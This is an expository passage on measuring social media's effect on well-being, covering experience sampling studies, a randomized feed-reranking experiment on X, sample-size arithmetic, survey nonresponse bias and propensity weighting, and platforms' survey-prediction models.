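In experience sampling, people report on their phones several times a day how they feel and what they have just been doing, and researchers later test whether the two are connected. Participants don't have to work out how a feed affects them, so hindsight and self-image are less likely to distort their answers than in regret surveys. In those surveys, people judge their own time online, and their answers depend on what they imagine they would have done instead.

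### How the method works

Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2013), in *Facebook Use Predicts Declines in Subjective Well-Being in Young Adults*, texted 82 people in Ann Arbor, Michigan, whose average age was 19.5. The texts came five times a day for two weeks, at random moments between 10 a.m. and midnight. Each linked to five questions, answered on sliders from 0 to 100, about how people felt, how worried and lonely they were, how much they had used Facebook since the last text, and how much they had talked to others in person or by phone. The question about feelings always came first and the one about Facebook came near the end, so thoughts of Facebook were less likely to influence the first answer.

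Participants answered 83.6% of the texts, which is typical of these studies. But people skip prompts when they are driving, working or enjoying dinner with friends, so their mood at those moments goes unrecorded. Pay probably helps keep response rates up. Kross and colleagues gave each person $20 and a chance to win an iPad. A platform that prompts its users without paying them should expect far fewer answers.

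Researchers can use such data to make comparisons between people or within one person over time. Suppose Ana spends an hour a day on social media and rates her happiness at 75 on average, while Ben spends three hours and averages 60. Comparing Ana with Ben suggests that social media makes people unhappy. But suppose Ben rates himself at 62 on his four-hour days and 58 on his two-hour days. He feels better on the days he uses social media more, and something else in his life may explain why he is less happy than Ana. To make comparisons within one person, researchers subtract each person's own average from their answers, which removes the influence of anything about the person that stays the same during the study, such as income or temperament.

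The two comparisons can also give opposite results in real data. *Smartphone use in a large US adult population* (2025) followed 10,099 adults for four weeks, logging their phone use and collecting daily mood ratings. People who spent more time on non-social-media apps reported lower moods, but each person's mood tended to be better when they used those apps more than usual.

To get closer to cause and effect, Kross and colleagues used the order of events. Their model was roughly

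mood now = *a* + *b* × Facebook use since the last text + *c* × mood at the last text

Including the earlier mood means that *b* does not simply reflect people who felt bad at two o'clock and still feel bad at five, but it does not prove that Facebook use affects mood. If a friend cancels dinner at four, someone may spend the next hour on Facebook and report a bad mood at five, and that mood will be counted as an effect of Facebook even though the friend caused it. Kross and colleagues concede that only experiments that change how much people use Facebook can establish the cause.

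### Average links between use and mood

In the Michigan study, the more people used Facebook, the worse they felt at the next text message. Each extra ten points on the Facebook-use slider was associated with a mood 0.8 points worse on a 100-point scale. People's mood did not predict how much they would use Facebook next, which counts against the idea that they turned to it when they felt bad. Loneliness did predict Facebook use, but the link between Facebook and mood remained after controlling for loneliness. Talking to people in person or by phone was associated with better moods.

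Facebook use had no link with mood in periods when people had little direct contact with others, and the link was strongest when they had a lot. This does not fit the obvious explanation for the link, that Facebook leaves people isolated. Kross and colleagues suggest that direct contact may prompt more comparisons with others on Facebook or make those comparisons hurt more.

Heavier users also finished the two weeks less satisfied with their lives than their earlier answers would have predicted. A person whose average use was one standard deviation higher ended up about 0.12 standard deviations less satisfied. The paper's title refers to "declines", but average life satisfaction rose slightly over the study, from 4.96 to 5.13, so the finding is about heavier users compared with lighter ones. The researchers recruited people for "a study on Facebook", so some may have guessed its purpose.

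Larger and later studies have mostly found weaker links. In *Smartphone use in a large US adult population*, time on social media apps had no overall association with mood, either at the time or later, but the link between social media use and mood the following week was stronger among younger adults than older ones. *Bidirectional Associations of Adolescents’ Momentary Social Media Use and Negative Emotions* reports that most experience sampling studies measure use and mood at the same moment and find no link. Such studies cannot show which came first, so they are a weak test of whether social media changes how people feel later.

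### Differences from one person to another

Social media use can be linked to better mood in some people and worse mood in others, even when the average link is zero. Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, prompted 63 people aged 14 and 15 six times a day for a week and received 2,155 answers. Each prompt asked how happy they were and how they had used their three favorite platforms in the past hour. On average, they were no happier or unhappier when they had used social media. The researchers also estimated, for each person, the link between happiness and passive use, meaning looking at others' posts without responding. It was positive for 46%, negative for 10% and close to zero for 44%.

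These percentages are rough because each adolescent gave only about 34 answers. Beyens and colleagues counted correlations beyond 0.1 as positive or negative links, but with 34 answers, a correlation will be more than 0.1 from zero over half the time even if the true value is zero. Their statistical model pulls extreme estimates toward the group average, and it found more variation in passive use than chance would easily explain, so some of the differences are probably real.

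*Changing or stable?* compared two experience sampling studies of the same adolescents to test whether those who appeared helped or harmed by social media in the first study appeared so again in the second. The average effects on mood were practically zero, at −0.01 and 0.02. The correlation between each person's effect in the first study and in the second was only 0.11, even though people's average mood stayed stable. Either the effect of social media on a person changes over time, or a few weeks of answers are not enough to measure it. Either way, a platform would be unwise to label some users as vulnerable after one round of prompts and permanently change their feeds.

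van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse platforms, diverse effects*, collected far more answers from each person. From January to May 2023, 479 Dutch adolescents aged 14 to 18 filled in a short diary every evening for 100 days, at one euro per entry, and produced 44,211 entries. They copied their time on each platform from their phone's screen-time data and rated how happy they had felt that day. On days when they used social media more than usual, they were less happy, with an effect of −0.08 standard deviations. From the spread of the answers, an extra hour and a half or so went with happiness about one point lower out of 100. The link was negative for 64% of the adolescents and positive for 11%.

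That 64% is far higher than the 10% in the 2020 study, partly because van der Wal and colleagues counted any link beyond 0.05, while Beyens and colleagues required 0.1. If the individual effects follow a bell curve, a threshold of 0.1 would cut the 64% to roughly 40%, which is still four times as many. The diaries also asked about a whole day, while the 2020 prompts asked about the past hour. Someone could enjoy an hour of videos and still have a worse day because the videos displaced homework or sleep, although neither study tested this.

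The platforms had also changed. The 2020 study asked about WhatsApp, Instagram, Snapchat, YouTube and in-game chat. By 2023 many adolescents were spending time on TikTok, and van der Wal and colleagues suspected that feeds of recommended videos had caused the worse results.

### Differences between kinds of use

To check this, they repeated the analysis for each of the five most popular platforms. The table shows, in standard deviations, how people felt on days when they used a platform more than usual.

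| Platform | Happiness | Satisfaction with oneself | Closeness to friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| YouTube | −0.08 | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| Instagram | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| Snapchat | +0.03 | +0.01 | +0.09 |
| WhatsApp | 0.00 | +0.01 | +0.17 |

The platforms with ranked feeds of videos and pictures did worse than the two that people mostly use for messaging. This matches the regret studies, in which people rarely regretted messages but often regretted feeds.

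van der Wal and colleagues conclude that social media contributes to mental health problems in most adolescents, which goes further than the diaries allow. People reported their use and their mood on the same evening, about the same day. The model accounts for the previous day's mood but not for anything that happened in between, and a lonely Saturday could produce both low spirits and four hours of TikTok. The WhatsApp result illustrates the problem. People probably message their friends more on days when they are making plans with them, so feeling close to friends may cause the messages as much as the messages cause the closeness.

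According to a popular theory, active use, such as posting and messaging, is good for people and passive use is bad. *The associations of active and passive social media use with well-being*, by Valkenburg, van Driel and Beyens, reviewed 172 associations from 40 survey-based studies and found that most did not support the theory. The studies had defined active and passive use in 36 different ways. The 2020 experience sampling study shows why the division is too crude to be useful for ranking. It counted reading WhatsApp messages as passive use, yet adolescents were on average happier when they had done it. The passive category includes both a message from a friend and a stranger's video in a recommended feed, although only the video reached the person through ranking.

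Prompts can also ask whether an activity feels meaningful. Lukoff, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Smartphone Use Meaningful or Meaningless?*, point out that pictures of kittens may cheer someone up but feel meaningless, while apologizing to a former partner may be sad but meaningful. For two weeks, their software on the Android phones of 45 American adults recorded 86,402 app uses and asked questions about 9,318 of them, about 13 a day per person. People answered 86% of the prompts and took a median of 11 seconds.

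Some prompts, sent just after people had closed an app, asked them to rate on a seven-point scale how much they felt they had spent their time on something meaningful. Browsing social media scored 0.67 points lower than getting something done, and entertainment scored 0.56 lower. Communication scored about the same as getting something done. Ratings were a further 0.68 points lower when people used the phone to pass the time rather than for a specific purpose. Browsing social media to pass the time would therefore score about 1.35 points below using the phone purposefully to get something done. In interviews, several people attributed the lack of meaning to losing control over what they were doing, much like the unwanted scrolling in the two-selves model. Others said that even meaningless use could be worthwhile as a short escape from a bad day.

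"Meaningful" is closer than "happy" to what people endorse on reflection, but it has its own bias because many participants seemed to equate meaning with productivity. A feed that showed only what people call meaningful might exclude jokes.

### From time spent to the posts themselves

A platform cannot tell from any of these results which posts to show. *Characterizing Adolescent Social Media Experiences and Links to Momentary Affect* is one of several recent works that call for researchers to study what young people experience on social media instead of relying on total time spent. For a feed, that means linking each mood report to the posts the person saw before it.

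Phone logs can do part of this. The software that Lukoff and colleagues used recorded which app was open, so nobody had to remember it. But participants described 54% of their Facebook uses as browsing and 25% as communication, and a log that records only "Facebook" cannot separate the two. *Digital Data Donation With Adolescents* describes a trial of a more detailed method, in which young people answer three mood surveys a day for two weeks and give researchers the data that platforms hold about them, such as the videos they viewed. Researchers could then check whether someone's satisfaction with their body fell after they watched videos about bodies. A platform would not need donations, because it already has a record of every post it showed.

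Even with perfect logs, outside events such as a friend cancelling dinner remain a problem, because people in a bad mood may choose different posts. Changing the feed at random and asking about mood inside it solves this. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) did so in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, the experiment on political hostility with 1,256 American users of X. The emotion figures here come from the preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). The press release for the *Science* version, on the news service EurekAlert!, also reports changes in anger and sadness but gives no numbers.

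The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024:

1. A browser extension intercepted each participant's "For You" feed and sent it to a server.
2. A language model scored every political post on eight signs of hostility toward opponents or toward democracy, such as support for political violence. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile.
3. For the first three days, nobody's feed changed.
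4. For the next seven, some participants saw hostile posts pushed far down the feed. In a separate experiment, others saw extra hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had a control group with an unchanged feed.
5. From time to time, a colored post containing a slider appeared in the feed. Some of these asked how angry or sad and how excited or calm the person felt, from 0 ("none at all") to 100 ("extremely").

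The survey appeared at the same places in the changed and unchanged feeds, just after the spot where a hostile post had been or would have been. Each participant answered about 13 emotion surveys.

| Emotion while scrolling | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sad | −3.68 | +4.38 |
| Calm, excited | No significant change | No significant change |

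Because people were randomly assigned to feeds, these differences are effects of the ranking. They are also nearly symmetrical, which makes a fluke less likely. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how often people visited, how long they stayed, or how often they reposted or liked posts. The surveys showed that the feed was making people angrier, which the usual engagement measures would not have revealed.

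Piccardi and colleagues infer that the emotional effects were short-lived. When they asked people after the experiment how often they had felt each emotion while reading social media over the past week, the groups did not differ significantly. But this final survey was less sensitive because it offered five answers instead of a slider, relied on memory, and came only once. If the 727 people in the experiment with fewer hostile posts were split evenly, comparing their final answers alone could reliably detect only differences of about 0.2 standard deviations or more. The groups' feelings toward the other party still differed at the end, by about two degrees on a scale of 100.

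Because of where the surveys were placed, the anger results compare people who had just scrolled past a hostile post with people who hadn't, so they probably capture the reaction near its peak. The experiment also did not ask people which feed they preferred. Some may think politics should make them angry, and in the Twitter audit people did not ask for fewer attacks on their opponents.

### Why well-being rarely moves in ranking tests

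A five-point change in anger is a large effect for a platform test. Answers to questions about life as a whole almost never change that much. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Facebook compared its 2018 "meaningful social interactions" change with a six-month holdout, an internal survey of 100,000 people found no difference in well-being. Even the 0.5% rise in the number of people at the top level of satisfaction was tiny. It would raise a 20% share to 20.1%. In other large samples, answers to questions about whether the feed was relevant or showed people who mattered to the user changed barely or not at all.

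A person's well-being depends on their health, work, money and family, so a feed can change only a small part of it, and a ranking test changes only part of the feed. The experiment on X removed over 90% of hostile posts and made no measurable difference to the emotions people remembered a few days later, so an ordinary adjustment to a few ranking weights is unlikely to have a measurable effect.

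Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of diet videos, which are harmless to most people but may hurt someone with an eating disorder. The harm would hardly show up in an average over all users. They cite work on YouTube's recommender that tried to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users who saw the most of it, rather than for the average user.

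Finally, a test changes some people's feeds while their friends' feeds stay the same. If the harm comes from what everyone else is doing, as it did for the students who would have paid to have their whole university leave TikTok, a test on individuals will miss it. For such reasons, Cunningham and colleagues warn against treating a null result as proof that platforms have no effect on well-being.

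The other obstacle is arithmetic. Suppose a platform compares two equal groups on a well-being score. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of answers it needs in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

*d* is the difference measured in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detecting the effect. Because *d* is squared, detecting an effect one-fifth as large takes 25 times as many people.

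A platform needs fewer people if it also surveys them before the test, because their earlier answers explain part of the variation in their later ones. If the two sets of answers correlate at *r*, the platform needs 1 − *r*² times as many people. In the Michigan study, life satisfaction before and after the two weeks correlated at 0.86. The correlation would be lower over six months, so the table also shows 0.5.

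| Difference to detect | One survey | Earlier survey, correlation 0.5 | Earlier survey, correlation 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 standard deviations | 390 | 290 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 4,700 | 1,600 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 | 118,000 | 41,000 |

Most ranking changes move well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations, so a platform should plan for at least 6,300 people per group. Facebook's survey of 100,000 people could reliably detect a difference of about 0.018 standard deviations if half were in each group, or about 0.04 if only 5,000 were in the group without the change. The result therefore makes a substantial average effect unlikely, but the survey could easily have missed an effect of 0.01, which might still matter across a billion users.

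Satisfaction is no easier to measure, since a platform would need about 2.5 million answers in each group to detect a rise from 20% to 20.1% in the share of people reporting the top level.

One platform at the workshop suggested testing large ranking changes and asking users about the session they had just finished. Such a question is more closely tied to the feed than one about life in general, but covers more than a single post. In-feed mood surveys also fall between these two, and the experiment on X used them to detect an effect with only a few hundred people per group.

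All these figures are numbers of answers received. If one person in twenty replies, detecting a difference of 0.01 requires asking more than three million people in each group.

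## Who answers the surveys and how the results are corrected

Asking more people makes a survey less noisy, but it doesn't remove the bias that arises when the people who answer differ from those who don't. A survey records someone's real opinion only if the app shows them the question, they choose to respond, and they mean what they tap. Each step can introduce bias, and weighting the answers corrects only some of it.

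### Which views get a question

*Towards End-to-End Alignment* argues that Kuaishou's rule of waiting for seven seconds or half the video before asking produces answers based on a meaningful viewing experience. In Meta's test of the question about returning, by contrast, Bakhshi and colleagues placed surveys at random throughout the feed, whether the person had watched or skipped the video, so that the data would include skipped videos.

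The two rules can give very different results. Suppose an app shows a video to 1,000 people and 700 swipe away before Kuaishou's card could appear. If asked, 80% of the 300 who stay and 10% of the 700 who leave would say they were satisfied. If everyone shown the card answered, measured satisfaction would be 80% under Kuaishou's rule and 31% under random placement.

Kuaishou's figure describes people who kept watching the video, and it is useful if the platform separately predicts who will swipe away. Without that prediction, a video with a few devoted fans would seem to suit everybody. Placing surveys at random avoids this mistake, but some people then have to judge a video they saw for one second.

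How often someone uses the app can also affect their chance of getting a survey. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (Duan, Weng and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem at LinkedIn. If a platform surveys 1% of each day's commenters, someone who comments on one day of the month has a 1% chance of selection, and someone who comments on 20 days has an 18% chance. Rest periods between surveys have the opposite effect, because heavy users are more likely to have been surveyed recently.

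LinkedIn divides all its members into fixed random groups and surveys one group at a time, so how active members are doesn't affect when their turn comes. But people who don't open the app during their group's week still miss in-app surveys.

### Who responds

Most people ignore the card. Kuaishou attaches a questionnaire to about 0.5% of video views and gets answers to fewer than 2% of those, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer. The response rate was about 0.6% in LinkedIn's app. Low response rates do no harm in themselves if the people who respond are typical. Duan and colleagues give the error when they are not, which amounts to

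error in the average = (1 − *r*) × (average of those who answered − average of those who didn't)

where *r* is the response rate. At 0.6%, almost the entire difference between the two groups ends up in the result. Raising the rate tenfold, to 6%, would remove only about 5% of the error if the difference stayed the same. A platform therefore gains little from a brighter button that attracts more of the same people.

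Satisfied people are often more likely to answer surveys. At LinkedIn, members actively looking for a job were six times as likely to respond as other members (0.96% against 0.16%), and they were much more willing to recommend the app. Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues (2020) found in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* that the response rate for a large Google recommender rose with the rating people gave.

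Customer service chats provide evidence about people who don't give ratings, because a model can estimate their satisfaction from the conversation. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) concluded that customers who left no rating had probably had worse experiences than those who did. In *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026), the average estimated satisfaction was 3.62 for 537 surveyed chats and 2.91 for 8,343 others. Researchers could check those estimates only against chats that had a rating, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Social media platforms have no such transcript for users who scroll through videos without writing anything.

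Duan and colleagues warn that people who dislike a redesign are especially likely to answer a survey about it. A platform therefore cannot correct its surveys by assuming that people who don't respond are always less satisfied.

### Missing at random and not at random

Whether the platform can repair the damage depends on why the answers are missing. Statisticians distinguish three cases:

- Answers are *missing completely at random* if the chance of responding has nothing to do with people's opinions. An example is a fault that stops the card from loading on one phone in ten.
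- Answers are *missing at random* if the chance depends only on things the platform has recorded. Light users may respond less than heavy users, as long as happy and unhappy light users respond equally often.
- Answers are *not missing at random* if the chance depends on the missing answer itself, even among people whose records look the same.

The classic demonstration of the last case comes from Yahoo's online radio service, whose listeners could rate songs from one to five. In a 2006 study, listeners rated ten songs picked at random from a set of 1,000. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, compared these ratings with those the same people had given during normal listening. Among 5,400 participants, ratings of four and five were many times rarer for the random songs. About 1,700 of the random-song ratings covered a song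 the same person had already rated, and the two ratings mostly agreed, so people had not simply become harsher in the study.

Marlin and colleagues used a random sample from 400 of these listeners to estimate how likely the service was to already have a listener's rating of a song, depending on what the listener thought of it.

| Listener's opinion of the song, from 1 to 5 | Chance that the service held a rating |
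|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% |
| 2 | 1.1% |
| 3 | 2.7% |
| 4 | 6.3% |
| 5 | 22.5% |

A favorite song was therefore about 16 times as likely to have a rating as a hated one. Yet 78% of listeners said they rated songs they hated "very often", compared with 37% for songs they felt neutral about. This is probably because the station had learned to play what people liked, so they seldom heard songs they hated. Ranking on a social media feed also determines what people see before they decide whether to rate it.

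Allowing for these unequal chances cut the error in predicting ratings of the random songs from 1.21 points to 0.71. The gain depended on the random sample. When the model had to work out the chances partly for itself, it predicted much worse than with the chances fixed, though still better than a model that ignored the problem. It attributed almost all the missing ratings to songs that listeners would have rated two. Listeners had volunteered by clicking a link, so only the songs were sampled at random.

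### Weighting answers by the chance of getting them

The usual correction is inverse propensity weighting. A propensity is the probability that a given person answers. If people of a certain kind answer one time in 100, each answer from them counts as 100 people's. With *p* as the propensity and *y* as 1 for an unhappy answer and 0 for a happy one, the estimate is

share unhappy = sum of (*y* ÷ *p*) ÷ sum of (1 ÷ *p*)

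where both sums run over the people who answered. Take an invented survey that reaches 100,000 people.

| | Heavy users | Light users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People asked | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Answers | 2,000 (4%) | 500 (1%) | 2,500 |
| Unhappy answers | 600 (30%) | 300 (60%) | 900 (36%) |
| Weight of each answer | 25 | 100 | |
| Unhappy people after weighting | 15,000 | 30,000 | 45,000 (45%) |

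If the people who answered are typical of their group, 45% is the true figure, and the raw 36% is too low because heavy users gave four-fifths of the answers.

Now suppose that 60% of light users are still unhappy, but the unhappy ones are twice as likely to answer as the happy ones. If 1% of light users respond overall, the rates are 1.25% for the unhappy and 0.625% for the happy. The survey collects 375 unhappy answers and 125 happy ones, so 75% of light users appear to be unhappy. Weighting gives

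(600 × 25 + 375 × 100) ÷ 100,000 = 52.5%

The true figure is still 45%. The raw figure, 975 out of 2,500 or 39%, is closer to it than the weighted one. Too few light users responded, but those who did were disproportionately unhappy, so the two errors partly cancelled in the raw figure. Weighting corrected only the first. The platform could not detect the remaining error, because it would see exactly the same answers if light users responded at random and 75% of them really were unhappy.

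Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) applied this weighting to recommender systems in *Recommendations as Treatments*. They showed that if a person's true chance of answering is *P* and the platform estimates it as *P̂*, that person counts on average as *P* ÷ *P̂* people. In the example, an unhappy light user counts as 1.25 people and a happy one as 0.625.

Weighting matters for checking a model as well as for training it. Schnabel and colleagues took a set of film ratings, filled in the missing ones, and then hid all but 5%, leaving mostly high ratings visible. They compared two flawed sets of predictions. The first gave five stars to some one-star films, and the second gave five stars to the same number of four-star films. The second was better, with an average error of 0.026 stars against 0.102. Judged by the visible ratings alone, it looked far worse, at 0.173 against 0.011, because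 hardly any one-star ratings were visible to reveal the first set's mistakes. Weighting the visible ratings recovered both true errors.

On real data, weighting during training reduced the average error from 1.15 to 0.81 stars for the Yahoo songs, but only from 0.92 to 0.86 for coats. The coat ratings came from 290 paid workers, who each rated 24 coats they chose to look at and 16 picked at random. For the songs, the researchers used a small random sample to estimate how the chance that someone rated a song depended on the rating they gave it. For the coats, they estimated this chance only from facts about the people and the coats, which is closer to what a platform can do from its logs. The datasets also differ in other ways, but the comparison fits what the invented survey showed.

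Weighting makes the results noisier even when the propensities are right, because a few answers then have a large influence. By a standard approximation, the 2,500 weighted answers in the example give about the same precision as 1,600 unweighted ones. If some people answer only one survey in 10,000, a single answer from one of them counts as 10,000 people. Most systems therefore limit the weights, which adds a little bias but makes the results less noisy.

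### Estimating who will answer

Real platforms don't know anyone's propensity, so they train a model to estimate it. TikTok calls its version a survey-submit model. Yu and colleagues describe it as working alongside the model that predicts what people answer:

1. The training data are all the surveys TikTok has shown. A survey counts as a positive example if the person submitted an answer and as a negative example if not.
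2. The model estimates the chance of a submission separately for each kind of survey. It uses facts about the person and the video, and one of the most important is how many surveys the person has submitted before.
3. When TikTok trains the model of answers, it weights each answer by one divided by the estimated chance of submission.

The table shows the AUC, which measures how well the model of survey answers distinguished good responses from bad ones, before and after weighting. Yu and colleagues also ranked people by their estimated willingness to answer, and the last two columns cover the less willing half.

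| Survey | Everyone who answered | Least willing quarter | Next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.742 → 0.766 | 0.710 → 0.855 | 0.671 → 0.717 |
| Sexual content | 0.753 → 0.781 | 0.750 → 0.867 | 0.918 → 0.941 |
| Inappropriate content | 0.785 → 0.796 | 0.672 → 0.697 | 0.668 → 0.725 |

Weighting improved predictions in every case, and on two of the three surveys the gain was largest for the quarter of people least willing to respond. But these figures have no margins of error, and those for the least willing quarter may rest on few answers. Even with weighting, the model predicted only about half as many complaints about sexual content as that quarter made. More importantly, the table includes only people who answered, so the test cannot show whether people who never respond hold the same views as those who seldom do.

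In live tests, the weighted model reduced the share of answers that complained of sexual content by 1.44% and of inappropriate content by 3.53%. When Yu and colleagues also weighted the survey results, using the formula above, the drop in complaints about sexual content was 3.9%. They take the larger figure as confirmation of the method. It suggests that reluctant respondents benefited most, but the weights come from the same survey-submit model, so errors in that model would affect the check too.

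A better check uses actions that don't depend on answering a survey. Yu and colleagues tested how well the model ranked each person's videos by whether that person had liked, disliked or reported them. Adding the weighting to an already improved network raised this score by about 0.005 on each survey. The weighting improved the score on survey answers by only 0.002 or less, so much of the gain in the table disappeared with the better network. After launch, the whole system reduced reports by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%, but those results include everything the survey model does, not only the correction.

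The Google system that Christakopoulou and colleagues describe trains one network to make both predictions from the same facts about the person, item and context. About 2% of people responded, and the part that predicts responses learned faster when the researchers trained it on equal numbers of answered and ignored surveys, then adjusted its estimates to match the true response rate. They also limited the weights to the range set by the middle half of the predicted response rates. If that half ran from 1% to 2.5%, for example, each answer would count for between 40 and 100 people. Someone with a 0.2% chance of answering should count for 500 people but would count for only 100, so the people least likely to answer would remain underrepresented.

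In a live test, Christakopoulou and colleagues grouped people by how often they had answered past surveys. A measure of unsatisfying engagement fell significantly overall. It fell most among people who had answered less than 0.84% of the time and rose slightly among the most frequent respondents. A successful correction should produce this pattern, because the uncorrected model had favored the people who answered most.

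Meta instead chose its weights by covariate balancing. An ordinary propensity model predicts who will respond, but doesn't ensure that the weighted respondents resemble everyone else. Covariate balancing makes that resemblance part of the goal. Bakhshi and colleagues chose propensities so that the weighted respondents matched the target population on age group, region, time on the platform and levels of activity, and they trimmed extreme propensities. For each characteristic, they divided the remaining difference in averages by the standard deviation, and every result was below 0.1. For example, if daily use averages 60 minutes with a standard deviation of 40, the weighted respondents' average would have to be within four minutes of 60. This check covers only the characteristics on the list, so respondents could match on age and activity and still be more contented than other people.

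### What weighting cannot fix

Weighting cannot correct for answers that had no chance of being collected. Schnabel and colleagues' method requires every combination of person and item to have a probability above zero of producing an answer. Kuaishou's rule sets that probability to zero for videos that people skip at once, and posts that the ranking never shows have the same problem.

Weights based on a platform's records also can't remove the effect of opinions that the records don't reflect, but the platform can calculate how much this might matter. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) describes a method that assumes the true propensity lies within some distance of the estimate and trains the model for the worst case in that range. The same idea works for a simple average. In the first version of the invented survey, the usual margin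 of error around the weighted 45% is about 2.4 points. But if unhappy people in both groups could be anywhere from half to twice as likely to answer as happy ones, the true figure could be between 30% and 61%.

Duan and colleagues corrected LinkedIn's recommendation score, which runs from −100 to 100, in two ways. One method weighted small groups of similar members, and the other used a statistical model of individual answers. The two methods lowered the score by 6.5 and 6.4 points in the United States and by 10.9 and 11.5 points in Germany. Despite this agreement, both may have missed the same bias, because they relied mainly on how active members were and whether they were looking for a job. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much bias is left, because finding out would mean reaching the people who didn't respond.

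Random assignment does not solve the problem either, as *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out, because people in an A/B test still choose whether to answer. Suppose that 40% of users are unhappy under both versions of a feed, and that 2% of both happy and unhappy users respond under the old one. If the new version raises the response rate to 3% among unhappy users only, the survey will show unhappiness rising from 40% to 50%, even though the share of unhappy users has not changed.

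Careless answers are a separate problem, which Yu and colleagues leave to future work. Weighting can make it worse, because light users' answers get the largest weights and may be the least reliable. If 0.2% of all the people who see a card tap it by accident, accidental taps would make up one in 20 answers from heavy users, who respond 4% of the time, but one in five from light users, who respond 1% of the time.

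### Paying people and asking again

The remaining option is to get answers from people who would normally stay silent. Researchers sometimes use reluctant respondents to estimate how those who refuse would have answered. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) does this with an American election survey, using people's ratings of the interview to gauge their willingness to take part. On one question, the correction moved the results modestly toward the answer "gotten worse". The paper also cites earlier work showing that conclusions about well-being can depend on how hard researchers tried to reach people. A platform could compare people who answered the first survey card with those who answered only the fourth, although the second group may still differ from people who never answer.

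Paying people, as the Michigan mood study did, may get more of them to answer surveys. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) reports very low uptake of weekly surveys on a news service built for research, whose operators are considering incentives. A paid panel would also let a platform ask about skipped videos and randomly chosen posts. But people who join panels are unusual, and some will answer carelessly to collect the money. The platform could ask members to rate a few posts twice, some days apart, to identify those whose answers are inconsistent.

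A small paid sample is probably most useful for checking the weights on the cheap surveys. In the second version of the invented survey, 75% of the light users who answered were unhappy. If the platform picked light users at random from those who had ignored the card and paid them to answer, 500 replies would show that about 60% were unhappy, give or take four points. The platform could then tell that unhappy light users had been answering more often, and correct the estimate from 52.5% to about 45%. Some people would refuse even if paid. If 80% accepted, the error in the follow-up would be one-fifth of the difference between the share of unhappy users among those who accepted and the share among those who refused.

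## Predicting answers for posts nobody was asked about

Even perfectly corrected survey answers cover only a tiny fraction of what people see. At Kuaishou, fewer than one video view in 10,000 produces an answer. At that rate, someone who watches 200 videos a day would answer about once every 50 days, and a video with 5,000 views would average half an answer. But ranking a feed requires a number for every user and candidate post, including posts the user has not seen yet.

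For posts without survey answers, platforms use a survey prediction model, which estimates how a particular user would answer a question about a particular post. Cunningham and colleagues report that multiple platforms at their workshop had built one, and that five of the seven platforms were already using item-level surveys.

### How a model fills the gap

Predicting a survey answer works much like predicting a like:

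1. **Labels.** The platform collects the answers and usually sorts them into two groups. A Google recommender, for instance, counts ratings of 4 and 5 as satisfied and everything lower as dissatisfied.
2. **Features.** For each answer, the platform looks up what it knows about the user, the post and its creator, and often what its other models predicted the user would do.
3. **Training.** The software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its estimates fit the answers as closely as possible. Some platforms weight each answer by the chance of getting it, to correct for nonresponse.
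4. **Scoring.** The features exist for every user and post, whether or not anyone asked a question, so the trained model can estimate an answer for any pair.

The third step goes wrong if nearly all the labels are favorable, because a model can score well by predicting that everybody will be satisfied with everything. In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in the Google recommender by counting each dissatisfied answer several times during training. Weights of three or five worked best, and much larger weights made the predictions worse.

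The weighted model overestimates dissatisfaction, so the researchers adjusted its output by dividing the odds by the weight. For example, an estimated 50% chance of dissatisfaction means odds of one to one. With a weight of three, the adjusted odds are one to three, or a 25% chance.

### A small layer on top of engagement predictions

Facebook Reels already runs a large model that predicts what each person will do with each video. Meta built its User True Interest Survey model as a thin layer on top of it. The layer takes the large model's predictions, along with some data on the user's behavior and the video, and estimates the probability that the person would say the video matches their interests. Because the layer only has to learn how to combine these inputs, it can be trained on few survey answers.

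An invented version with three inputs shows how this can separate two videos that people watch equally eagerly:

score = −1 + 1 × chance of finishing + 10 × chance of sharing − 20 × chance of hiding

probability of a good answer = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−score))

Suppose a user has a 70% chance of finishing one video, a 3% chance of sharing it and a 0.1% chance of hiding it. The video's score is −0.02, which gives a probability of about 50%. For a second video, the chances are 80%, 1% and 5%. Its score is −1.1, which gives a probability of 25%, even though the user is more likely to finish it.

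Meta compared its model with the rule of thumb it had previously used to infer people's interests.

| Measure | Rule of thumb | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of all judgments that were right) | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |

Together these percentages imply that about 393 of every 1,000 rated videos counted as matching the viewer's interests. Out of 1,000 videos, the rule picked out roughly 369, of which about 178 were matches. The model picked out 411, of which about 260 were matches. Guessing "no match" every time would have been right 61% of the time, slightly more often than the rule. The model is a clear improvement on the rule, but more than a third of its picks are wrong.

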